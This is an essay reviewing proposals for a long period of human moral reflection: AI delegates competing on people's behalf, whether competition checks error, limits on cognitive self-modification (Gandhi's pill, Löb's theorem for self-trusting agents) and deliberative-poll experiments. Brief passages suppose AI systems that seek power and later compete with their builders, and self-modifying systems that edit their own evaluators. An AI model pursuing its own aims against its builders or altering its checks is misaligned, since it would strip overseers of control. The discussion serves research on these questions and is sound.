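AI delegates could make the separation much cleaner. Alice's AI would earn money, protect her and, if necessary, fight Bob's AI, while she read and argued in safety. Eventually her own efforts would be too small to affect the contest. Once she knew what she wanted, she would tell the AI how to use everything it had gained. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Carlsmith compares this to hiring a security guard for your children, where the guard does the work but your values direct it. He finds this picture strange and doubtful in many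 ways, though he thinks it has some merit.

The plan depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could also do, with about as much success. Money and security are useful for almost any purpose, so Alice's AI could acquire them before she had decided what to use them for.

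### AI systems that people can trust

Separating reflection from competition fails if the AI systems that compete on people's behalf have aims of their own. In the worst case, the best way for people to keep up with their rivals is to build AI systems that seek power, and these systems later compete with their builders too. Society would then pursue whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have.

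Even a loyal delegate would sometimes need instructions. Suppose Bob's AI offers a large share of the galaxy in return for a permanent promise not to create digital minds, and Alice hasn't decided whether such minds matter. She can't answer without finishing the reflection that her AI was protecting. A commenter on Christiano's essay expects arms races and new technology to raise more and more of these questions, until the humans are overwhelmed. Alice could tell her AI to refuse every irreversible deal, but she might lose a great deal of influence.

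### Protection for people who reflect slowly

AI systems might decide a contest in months, while ordinary humans could need decades of reflection to make up their minds. Christiano guesses that delaying space colonization would lose about a billionth of its value per year, so a delay of ten thousand years would lose only 0.001 per cent. But this assumes that everybody waits, and if only one party does, another may claim the nearby stars first.

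Christiano's best guess is that people would quickly agree to protect slow thinkers from a large loss, and would then reach their conclusions over years or decades. He isn't confident of this, and doesn't know whether the world would wait long enough for biological humans' deliberation to matter. Separating reflection from competition may therefore require a partial pause, at least in space.

Agreements also can't remove every disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that two rivals wasting resources on a race can agree to slow down, because both would gain. He contrasts them with "locusts", imaginary agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody could bargain with it, because it wants to burn galaxies. Other rivals might gain an advantage by lying, ignoring the suffering they cause, or having no frail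 human bodies to protect.

Small disadvantages could add up. Suppose Alice and a rival start out equal, and her resources shrink by 1 per cent a year relative to the rival's. After 500 years she would have less than 1 per cent of the total. This would matter less if defence were much easier than attack, since she could keep what she had. Some people have confidently told Carlsmith that defence is much easier in a war in space, but he is wary of relying on that claim.

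### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Alice and Bob may want to discuss a compromise slowly while their AIs compete at full speed. Alice or Bob could then become far more powerful than the other before they agree on anything. Before either knew who would win, both would have liked to promise to treat each other with respect.

Suppose Alice and a competitor each have an even chance of winning all the resources. Either would get 80 per cent of what they want from a tenth of the resources, and 98 per cent from nine-tenths. Without an agreement, each can expect to get 50 per cent. If they promise that the winner will give the loser a tenth, each can expect 89 per cent. But once Alice has won, sharing would reduce what she gets from 100 to 98 per cent and bring her nothing in return, so she would have no selfish reason to agree to it at that point.

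The competitors could negotiate in a hurry, but a detailed deal made quickly might rule out the kind of reflection they wanted. Christiano suggests two smaller promises. They could both promise not to learn the result of the contest until they had reached a better agreement. Or they could promise that, long after the contest, someone would predict in detail what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result, and divide the resources accordingly.

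Even if they had made no promises, Alice could simulate a Bob who believes that he is the real winner and that she is the simulation. If she arranged this carefully enough, she couldn't be sure he was wrong, since she might be a simulation that a victorious Bob was running to decide how well to treat her. If she demanded everything, she might give the real Bob a reason to leave her nothing. Because of this uncertainty, the two could bargain much as they would have before the contest.

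Christiano calls these approaches "pretty weird" and says he has no real story about how to cope with the problem. The simulation could help a winner who wanted to be fair, but a selfish one would have no reason to run it.

Some people would oppose decoupling from the start because it could take away the advantage of being rich enough to advertise their views. Christiano expects people with such advantages to use them while they can. Someone who only wants life from Earth to spread through the universe might also prefer to let competition shape people's values, because competition favours expansion. Pausing would have opponents too, since it would reduce the value of a strong army or an advanced AI.

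### Competition as a check on error

Christiano is also uneasy about decoupling that works perfectly, because people would keep their resources however badly they reasoned. He gives three examples. Alice doesn't care what happens with her resources and never wants to think seriously about it. Bob's community has such bad habits of reasoning that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. Charlie is careless, and given enough time he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. At present, all three would gradually lose influence to people who were more interested, more accurate or more careful. With their shares protected, they could devote enormous resources to projects that nobody really likes.

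A careful person could supply some of this discipline herself. She could look for choices that would make her lose in open competition and ask whether she still endorses them. She might be happy to keep spending half her income on the sick, for example, but would probably want to change if she would fall behind because her predictions are usually wrong. Christiano fears that most people aren't yet good enough at this to do without outside pressure.

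*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) gives competition a larger role. Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that competition produced human values. Kindness helps people form groups that can defeat individuals, and anger helps them punish cheats. Without such pressure, he expects values to drift, mostly for the worse. But he thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings. A commenter replied that people's treatment of other animals isn't encouraging. If Millidge is right about equal power, competition would do the least to protect the weak.

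### Whether groups left alone would stay in error

Dai pressed Christiano on whether people could reason well without competition. Dai suggested that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies conquered others, feared conquest or wanted to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, standards might decline or drift at random, and nobody knows how to prevent this.

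Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to errors that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to errors that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. On his figures, keeping competition would save only about 5 per cent of the potential value.

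Neither had much evidence. Dai pointed to people near him who judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and to others who became certain that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen. One of the latter, whom Dai had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. Dai conceded that these cases showed current decline but didn't show that it would be permanent. They also occurred in a world full of competition, so they are weak evidence about what would happen without competition.

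Dai gave two reasons drift could continue. People adopt beliefs partly as signals, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning could change like fashions. New technology such as social media can unintentionally disrupt good habits. He also wondered what would motivate people to think and argue once AIs competed on their behalf, since much discussion today helps people gain status and allies.

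Christiano saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. He guessed that Dai might expect more of it in a world where everyone was secure and well off. On that view, communist China may have recovered only because it failed to solve basic practical problems, and a rich society whose AIs solved them might never notice its mistake. Christiano didn't see much evidence for this view either. He noted that insecure property and threats of violence are essential to many stories of severe decline, and decoupling should reduce both. Dai asked what would make people "snap out of" bad ideas, but the exchange contains no clear answer.

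### The stagnation objection

The critique that compares a long reflection to a great stagnation makes a similar case about whole societies. A tribe whose beliefs became too destructive could no longer hunt, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. If a long reflection removed such pressures, beliefs could spread because they were fun to hold, signalled something attractive or stigmatised anyone who disagreed. Ending economic growth would make this worse because people could then get richer only at others' expense, so they would put more effort into moral arguments that they deserved a larger share.

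According to the critique, commerce and war can inform moral reflection because some moral questions depend on facts, such as what happens when people are free to make their own choices. This responds to the obvious objection that commerce and war teach people about the physical world, not about right and wrong. Practical work, on this account, also trains people to follow an argument carefully, which is useful in philosophy.

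The historical evidence is thin. The critique cites Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and its author knows of no great advance that resulted. But in 1804 the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, about four decades before surgeons in the West adopted ether. Competition also doesn't always reward accuracy, since a firm can profit from misleading advertising.

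The critique is aimed at a version of the reflection that sharply limits growth, which the critic considers a natural reading of the proposal but not the only one. Decoupling would avoid much of the objection because AI systems would keep the economy growing, but humans would no longer do the practical work that is supposed to train their judgement.

### Hanson's criticism

Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) objects to the amount of control a pause would require. Many small choices, each easy to reverse, can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Such coordination would amount to a world government, although Ord hopes a bare minimum of international rules would be enough.

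Hanson also doubts that the pause would end, because people would grow used to a static world of discussion and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision forever. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* similarly asks why people who had managed ten thousand years of shared philosophy would ever want to stop. *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (Shapiro 2017) raises a related objection about present-day politics, warning that people with intense preferences and plenty of resources can easily take over institutions for deliberation.

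Supporters of reflection answered Hanson in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suggested forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replied that if people ignore how hard a change is to reverse, perhaps nothing short of total extinction is irreversible. Another supporter observed that most human societies changed very slowly, so people may tolerate stasis better than Hanson thinks. But people comfortable with stasis would also be less likely to end it.

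The same commenter preferred an unrestrained "Age of Em", Hanson's scenario of a fiercely competitive economy of brain emulations, to an eternal reflection, whereas some supporters of reflection think such an economy would destroy most of what people value. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson suggests that weak competition between cultures has already let people drift back towards the attitudes of ancient foragers, including the belief that society must restrain competition to protect its shared values. On his account, the wish for a protected reflection may itself be a result of this drift.

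His criticism applies less to decoupling, since ordinary change would continue. It would apply again if protecting slow thinkers required a worldwide ban on settling space.

### Safe competition and temporary restrictions

Christiano hopes for an arrangement that keeps some of the discipline of competition without its drawbacks. One option is to allow competition only in safer areas. States could compete to be good places to live, for example, instead of fighting wars. MacAskill likewise thinks where people choose to migrate is some evidence of which societies are better.

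Migration can be misleading evidence of which society is better. The stagnation critique describes a society that has almost no children and attracts immigrants from a slightly less happy society that does raise children. Migration would make the first society look better, although it couldn't survive without the second. MacAskill also suggests that rules might be needed to stop any country from becoming too populous, and such rules could close the most popular countries to newcomers.

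Safe competition would also miss some moral errors. A country that mistreats animals or digital minds may still be a delightful place for humans to live. Prediction contests would expose the false beliefs of Bob's community, but would do nothing about Alice's indifference and little about Charlie's carelessness.

The other option is to restrict what people may do until they have shown reasonably high competence. Charlie might have to pass a test before building a powerful AI. Christiano is most inclined to limit some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make possible, because he thinks the ability to lock in a bad view is the main cause of the avoidable losses. This seems more promising than trying to correct everyone's reasoning. Bob's community could believe what it liked, but it couldn't order its AIs to enforce those beliefs forever. The restriction would leave people time to change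 their minds, though it wouldn't give them a reason to.

Whoever set the test could define competence as agreement with themselves. If people had to pass before the restrictions ended, the restrictions might last forever, as Hanson fears. If they ended on a fixed date, Charlie could build his AI even if he had not become more careful.

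## Limits on self-modification and cognitive enhancement

Another proposed safeguard limits how far and how fast anyone may alter the minds that do the reflecting. Charlie, the careless man who might have to pass a test before building a powerful AI, could try to pass it by altering his brain. Drugs, implants or gene therapy might one day give him more patience or a better memory, and if he were an emulation, engineers could edit his software. Such changes might make people much better at moral philosophy, but they could also damage the judgement people would need to notice that something had gone wrong.

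### Changing the mind that judges

Suppose a bad argument convinces Nadia that animals can't suffer. She still has her memory, her patience and her dislike of contradictions, and any of these could help her find the mistake later. But suppose she has an operation to improve her concentration, and it also dulls the confusion she feels when two of her beliefs conflict. She will make more mistakes and notice fewer of them. She will probably say the operation went well, because she feels confused less often.

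Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that whenever a system modifies itself, some part of it has to stay the same, at least during the change. Some designs for self-improving machines reserve such a part, such as the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite is beneficial, and that keeps its standard of proof fixed. Perrier asks what happens when a system can also edit its evaluators and its picture of itself. He treats updating the system and telling things apart as two operations, *U* and *D*, and looks at the difference *UD* − *DU*, which is zero when their order doesn't matter. If the difference isn't zero and the system's picture of itself depends on *D*, the difference usually affects that picture too, although it cancels out in special cases.

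This algebra cannot show how often an operation would harm a real person's judgement, but it fits a practical rule of not modifying whichever faculty people will use to check the result.

### Small steps, one at a time

Christiano expects technology to transform the world within the next 50 to 100 years, but he wants the people doing the reflecting to change much more slowly. They would welcome relief from hunger and illness but would not make themselves much smarter just because they could. They would change the traits they fear or dislike in themselves cautiously, one piece at a time, while moral philosophers and psychologists looked for clues about the next step. He accepts that a stranger life might be better, but he thinks people should put it off because "we still have a job to do".

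Dividing a change into small steps doesn't automatically make it safer. Suppose a single large increase in Nadia's intelligence has a 20 per cent chance of corrupting her, and her doctors divide it into 100 smaller ones. If each step carries a hundredth of the risk, the total is still about 18 per cent. If small changes are disproportionately safe, with a risk of 0.02 per cent each, the total falls to 2 per cent. But if every operation carries a 1 per cent risk however little it changes, the total rises to 63 per cent. The main benefit of small steps is that people can stop partway, provided they notice a problem in time and can still undo the last change.

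Making one change at a time helps to identify what caused a shift in a person's values. If someone gets a better memory, a calmer temper and a faster mind in the same week and then loses interest in animals, nobody will know which change to blame. However, changes that are harmless alone may be harmful together, and this rule would not reveal that until several had accumulated. Ten modifications can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so nobody could test them all.

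A waiting period after each change would give slow effects time to appear. A calmer temper might seem like a pure improvement for years before anyone noticed that it had made someone indifferent to injustice. Waiting ten years after each of 1,000 modifications would take 10,000 years. Christiano thinks people would lose very little by such a delay, but only if everyone waited.

The organisers could also keep a comparison group of unmodified people and give them the same books and experiences. Suppose that after ten years, 60 per cent of the modified people and 20 per cent of the unmodified ones think that the suffering of wild animals doesn't matter. If the organisers assigned people to the groups at random, the modification probably caused most of the difference. They still wouldn't know which group was right, but they would have a reason to investigate, and they would have people whose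 judgement the modification hadn't affected. If the enhancement worked well, though, the unmodified people would find the discussion increasingly hard to follow, and they could reasonably ask to be enhanced too.

### Gandhi and the pill

A series of self-modifications can lead people somewhere they would have refused to go, even if they approve each one. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows what he would do after taking it. Then someone offers him the same amount to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, so he takes the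 pill. Then he gets the same offer again.

Suppose Gandhi decides that 95 per cent is the lowest level he can be sure of, and plans to stop after five pills. By the time he has to refuse the sixth, he cares a little less about nonviolence, and 90 per cent looks as acceptable to him as 95 per cent did when he made the plan. If he will always accept a drop of five points from his current level, he will never stop.

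| Reluctance to kill now | Lowest level he accepts | Total payment when he reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $5 million |
| 95% | 90% | $10 million |
| 50% | 45% | $55 million |
| 5% | 0% | $100 million |

If Gandhi foresees this and has no way to prevent it, he should refuse even the first pill and give up $1 million, although one pill would barely change him. Alexander suggests that Gandhi instead fix a limit in advance, for example by giving his most treasured possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. He would then end up with $5 million and 95 per cent of his reluctance. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people settle on the same arbitrary point without communicating. There is little difference between 95 per cent and 94, but once Gandhi has crossed the line he chose, he has no equally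 convincing place to stop.

The penalty has to deter Gandhi even after the pills have changed his values. If the possessions were his writings on nonviolence, he might care less about losing them with each pill. The friend must also keep his own values, and must refuse if Gandhi asks, after five pills, to move the fence to 90 per cent.

Some slippery slopes don't depend on changing anyone's values. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003), a law-review article, includes slopes on which one step lowers the cost of the next. A society that had built clinics and trained surgeons for memory implants could offer mood implants more cheaply, and might start doing so even if its opinion of them hadn't changed. People who limit memory implants might therefore want to limit mood implants at the same time.

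A fence protects whatever values a person has when she builds it, including bad ones. A slave owner who could take pills that each reduced his contempt for the people he owned by 1 per cent would remain a slave owner if he set a fence at 95 per cent of his original contempt. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) suggested that humanity should tie some of its limits to the values of people in 2026, because a society whose values nearly everyone alive today would hate has probably fallen for some fanatical ideology. But the commenter conceded that past civilisations would have used the same rule to lock in the obedience of wives to their husbands.

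### Editing values directly

A more selective rule would let people improve their memory or reasoning but forbid them to edit what they care about. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies idealised agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that judges each future by the goals it would have then has a reason to adopt goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. It avoids this if it foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present goals. A person who used the first method would approve an operation that made her care only about counting blades of grass, provided she would have grass to count. She would refuse it if she judged it by her present goals, but a slave owner who did the same would also refuse an operation that made him care about his slaves.

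It is also hard to tell which changes affect values. Greater empathy would improve Nadia's ability to understand other people, but it would also change what she wants for them. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* distinguishes wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. People can want things they don't enjoy and enjoy things they don't approve of. An operation that made them want only what they approve of would look like an improvement in self-control, but it would also settle the conflict between wanting and approving in favour of approval. As in Armstrong's example of the woman who gives up one of two conflicting values, perhaps nobody would feel a need to reopen the question.

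A complete ban would rule out some of the changes Christiano has in mind, such as removing a trait that people have long disliked in themselves. The organisers could let people remove impulses they have consistently wanted to lose for many years, but still forbid them to install new moral conclusions. This would help someone with a violent temper, but it would also let a member of a strict sect remove her doubts if she had been ashamed of them for long enough.

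### Trusting a more capable successor

Nadia can't check in advance everything that a smarter version of her would think, because she would already have to be that smart. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, were in a similar position. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that they couldn't predict its moves, but their knowledge of how it searched through possible games justified them in believing that it was trying to win. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that any self-improving agent must reason about its smarter successors in this abstract way.

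Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied one form of this reasoning in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, whose important properties repeat from one version to the next as tiles repeat across a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, within a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The simple argument for doing so has three steps:

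1. The successor will act only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. Writing □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", the theorem is:

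if *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*

The agent can therefore vouch only for successor actions that it has already proved safe itself, which it can't do if it can't predict what the successor will do. If *T* proved the second step for every statement, it would prove it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

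The agent could build a successor that uses a weaker system, since a suitable stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each version would have to be weaker than the last. An agent that began 100 levels up could approve a chain of 100 successors, but the last one could not approve a successor of its own.

A commenter on an introduction to the problem asked why a conditional proof wouldn't be enough. The agent may be able to prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable if its own is. A person would probably accept this, but an agent that requires an unconditional proof can't. If its designers add the assumption that its reasoning system, *T*, is reliable, they create a stronger system that can't prove its own reliability either.

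### Whether the obstacle applies to people

Nadia doesn't demand a formal proof before she trusts someone, so Löb's theorem doesn't show that she can never trust a smarter version of herself. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, though they considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities.

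Demski and colleagues sketch some first results for agents of this kind. One is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks, and if it doesn't get stuck in bad plans by failing to coordinate with itself. They call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and later replace it with others, including that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and never forces another modification. A smarter Nadia would respond differently to almost everything, and might want to become smarter still. Her organisers would also need a different guarantee, that she will stay able to notice her mistakes even if this leads her to change many of her other values.

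Small errors would still accumulate. One researcher working on the obstacle imagined an emulation of a critic trying to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, using only careful human reasoning to decide which ones are safe. The researcher expected the emulation either to end up with very different values or to realise that he couldn't be confident enough to make most of the changes. Keeping the total risk over a billion changes below 1 per cent would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 100 billion per change, and the researcher knew of no way to reach such confidence except formal proof. The critic replied that engineers already verify complex programs by choosing designs that are easy to check.

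In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests that self-modifying programs should require a proof that each modification preserves a given property. This could work well for a property that engineers can define, such as never deleting a certain file. But nobody knows how to write "this person still cares about honesty" as a statement that a computer could check.

Without proofs, Nadia would have to decide how far to defer to her enhanced self. The philosopher Briggs (2009) examines the related question of when people should adopt the beliefs they expect to have later. Someone who is nearly certain that she will respond to new evidence by the rules of probability should defer almost completely to her later beliefs. Suppose Nadia is 30 per cent confident that insects suffer, and her enhanced self is 90 per cent confident. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the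 enhancement worked, and that a failed enhancement would have been just as likely to produce the new opinion. If it failed, she would ignore that opinion. Her confidence should then be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 per cent. With only a 50 per cent chance that the enhancement worked, it should be 60 per cent. But the unenhanced Nadia has to estimate that chance, and she may be a poor judge of it.

### Flaws that more time may not fix

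Strict limits would also preserve people's existing flaws. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the term "long reflection" seems to imply that people mainly need more time to think. Dai argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. He adds that human morality works largely as a status game that discourages careful thought in most places. People with these flaws could think for ten thousand years and still reach a bad conclusion, or stop early out of overconfidence. He therefore wants humanity to correct the flaws before it builds extremely powerful technologies.

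This argument for enhancement is weaker than it may appear, because Dai chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with greater intelligence or help from AI. He hopes to build on the progress humans have somehow made on them over a very long time, and wants to preserve the conditions that allowed it. The designers of an enhancement would also have the flaws it was supposed to remove. If they were overconfident about philosophy, they would probably be overconfident about which changes would make someone better at it.

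Ord replied to Dai that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing, and that Dai's list helps show how people would have to change during a long reflection. He is more optimistic than Dai because humanity has made great progress over three thousand years, often in very difficult conditions. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai thinks the flaws themselves prevent any such assurance in the early stages. Slow development would not help much against a change that makes people worse at noticing traps.

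Another commenter doubted that all the supposed flaws are flaws, arguing that the desire for status motivates most people to do anything at all and that little might replace it if it were removed. The commenter also saw FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, as a case of fraud and bad incentives, whereas Dai had cited it as an example of philosophical overconfidence. People who disagree about what went wrong in such a recent case would probably also disagree about which trait to fix.

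### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord challenge a different assumption, that the present level of human ability is the right one. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they consider people who think that making humans more intelligent would be bad overall, and ask whether making humans less intelligent would be good. Someone who rejects both changes is claiming that human intelligence is already at or near its best possible level. Bostrom and Ord think such a person should explain why. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect that the person just prefers the status quo.

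They also describe a case meant to separate this bias from reasonable worries about the burdens of changing. A dangerous chemical enters the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, so people use gene therapy to raise it by the same amount. Later the chemical disappears from the water, and everyone will become more intelligent unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to stop this, and it is hard to see why someone who wouldn't should have opposed a similar increase in the first place.

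A person can answer the test by citing the risks of the change itself. Suppose reflection without enhancement has a 30 per cent chance of going well. With enhancement, it has a 50 per cent chance if the enhancement does no hidden damage, and no chance if it does. Enhancement is then worthwhile only if the risk of hidden damage is below 40 per cent. The risk of damage supports limits on the speed and method of enhancement, but is no reason to keep people at their present level once a safe method exists.

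The test is weaker when applied to values. If someone asks Gandhi why his current level of reluctance to kill is best, he can reply that he judges every alternative by the values he has, so it is no coincidence that he prefers his own level. He can't say the same about his memory, because he isn't particularly attached to forgetting things. But the slave owner could defend his contempt in the same way, so Gandhi's reply explains why he would refuse the pill without showing that he is right.

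### Who would enforce the limits

Someone who secretly breaks the limits may become richer, more persuasive or better at avoiding detection. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the gain from breaking the limits is *G* and the penalty is *L*, a person can expect to lose by breaking them when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*G*. The penalty must therefore exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, nine times the gain if it is 10 per cent, and 99 times the gain if it is 1 per cent. Enhancement could both lower *p* and raise *G*, and no penalty would deter a person who expected to become powerful enough to abolish it.

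Inspectors could enhance themselves to keep up, but they would be the first people to exceed the limits, and everyone else would have to trust them. They might do better to control the clinics, drugs and computers that enhancement requires, since these may be easier to find than an altered mind. Whoever ran the hardware for emulations could look for changes directly. Volokh also lists slippery slopes that begin with the need for enforcement, in which a mild rule is easy to evade, so people accept harsher measures to make it work. In this way, a ban on a few brain implants could lead to compulsory brain scans for everyone.

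The organisers could reduce the temptation by offering each approved enhancement to everybody at once, so that nobody had to cheat to keep up. This would leave no comparison group unless enough people volunteered to go without. It also wouldn't stop people from using unapproved enhancements to get ahead. Separating reflection from competition would weaken that motive only if people trusted the separation to last.

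Gandhi's friend can enforce the limit because he takes no pills himself and gains nothing if Gandhi does. Humanity has no such outsider, since everyone able to enforce a worldwide limit could also benefit from breaking it. Several groups could watch one another, but they might all agree to relax the rules, as Gandhi would after each pill. A single authority strong enough to prevent that might also be able to derail moral progress permanently, and Dai thinks nobody should have that power.

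## What experiments with human deliberation show

Nobody can test these safeguards on a reflection that lasts for centuries, but researchers have studied ordinary people deliberating for hours or days. Their experiments help show when discussion corrects people's views and when it only pushes them further the way they already leaned. The results depend heavily on who is in the group and how the discussion is run.

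### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after discussing the subject together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the idea well known in political theory, gives two main explanations for it.

One reason a group's views can grow stronger after discussion is that its members hear mostly one side. Suppose six people who favour a carbon tax meet to talk about it, and each knows three arguments for the tax and one against. If the arguments in favour are all different but everyone has the same argument against, they all leave knowing eighteen arguments for the tax and one against. They would naturally support it more strongly afterwards, even if none of them reasoned badly. Their mistake would be to treat what they heard as a fair sample of the arguments.

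The other explanation is that people want to compare favorably with the rest of the group. A woman who considers herself unusually worried about the climate may find that everyone else in the room is just as worried. She takes a stronger position to set herself apart, and so do the others. Anyone with doubts may stay quiet for fear of being shunned, which also keeps their arguments out of the discussion.

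These explanations suggest different remedies. A balanced briefing or a few opponents could supply the missing arguments, while a private vote would reduce the pressure to impress anyone. Polarization also affects the plan to run many reflections in parallel, because an isolated community that starts from one tradition is a like-minded group. Polarization could drive such communities apart and make each more uniform, and organisers who compared them later might overestimate how much careful thought divides people.

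### Two cities in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

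Opinions within the two camps also became more alike, even in what people wrote anonymously, as *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) points out. People had no reason to pretend to agree with their neighbours on an anonymous form, so the discussions seem to have changed what they really thought. A secret ballot at the end of a discussion may therefore come too late to prevent polarization.

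The study was small, and no group mixed people from the two cities, so it can't show whether having opponents in the room would have prevented the change. It also measured opinions after a single round of discussion and doesn't show how long the change lasted.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll, which is meant to block both causes of polarization. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and then invite them to a meeting, usually over a long weekend. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks the briefing materials for balance. The organisers divide participants at random into small groups, each with a moderator trained to give no hint of his own views. The groups agree on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again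 in private. Nobody has to vote in front of the group, and the groups don't try to reach a consensus.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also expect this design to change how people reason. They draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours from reasoning to be accurate. People reason more for accuracy when they expect to have to justify their judgements or think those judgements will have consequences.

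The largest test described in that paper, America in One Room, took place at a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. 523 registered voters completed the weekend, meeting in groups of about 13, and the organisers also surveyed a control group of 844 people who stayed at home. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, and some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
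|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees resettle in the United States | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live and work in the country | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

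At the start, the parties were extremely polarized on 26 of the 47 proposals. Their average positions moved closer together on 22 of these, while the control group hardly changed. Each party also felt warmer towards the other, with Democrats' average rating of Republicans rising by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14.

People who had given the most extreme answers moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement was unavoidable, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down. But they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes.

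Discussion didn't bring the parties together on everything. The gap on a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, grew slightly. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarized. Fishkin and colleagues expected deliberation to reduce disagreement where people had formed their opinions by listening to one side, but they never claimed that it always would.

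### Whether the changes lasted

Most of the changes in policy opinions did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months after the weekend. The participants had moved a long way back towards their old positions, and the effect on their views relative to the control group seemed to have disappeared.

Participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's a year after the weekend. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants but by only 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the election campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. Their knowledge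 of party control had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they must have picked it up later on their own.

This explanation may account for only part of the gap. The researchers estimate that the change in policy views over the weekend made people about 2 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Biden, and about 6 points more likely among those with moderate, slightly left-leaning views. The recruiters also appear to have assembled the control group separately instead of randomly splitting one pool of people willing to travel, and people who will give up a weekend to talk about politics may differ from those who only answer surveys. However, the two groups had similar attitudes to their opponents at the start, and similar scores on five of seven political knowledge questions.

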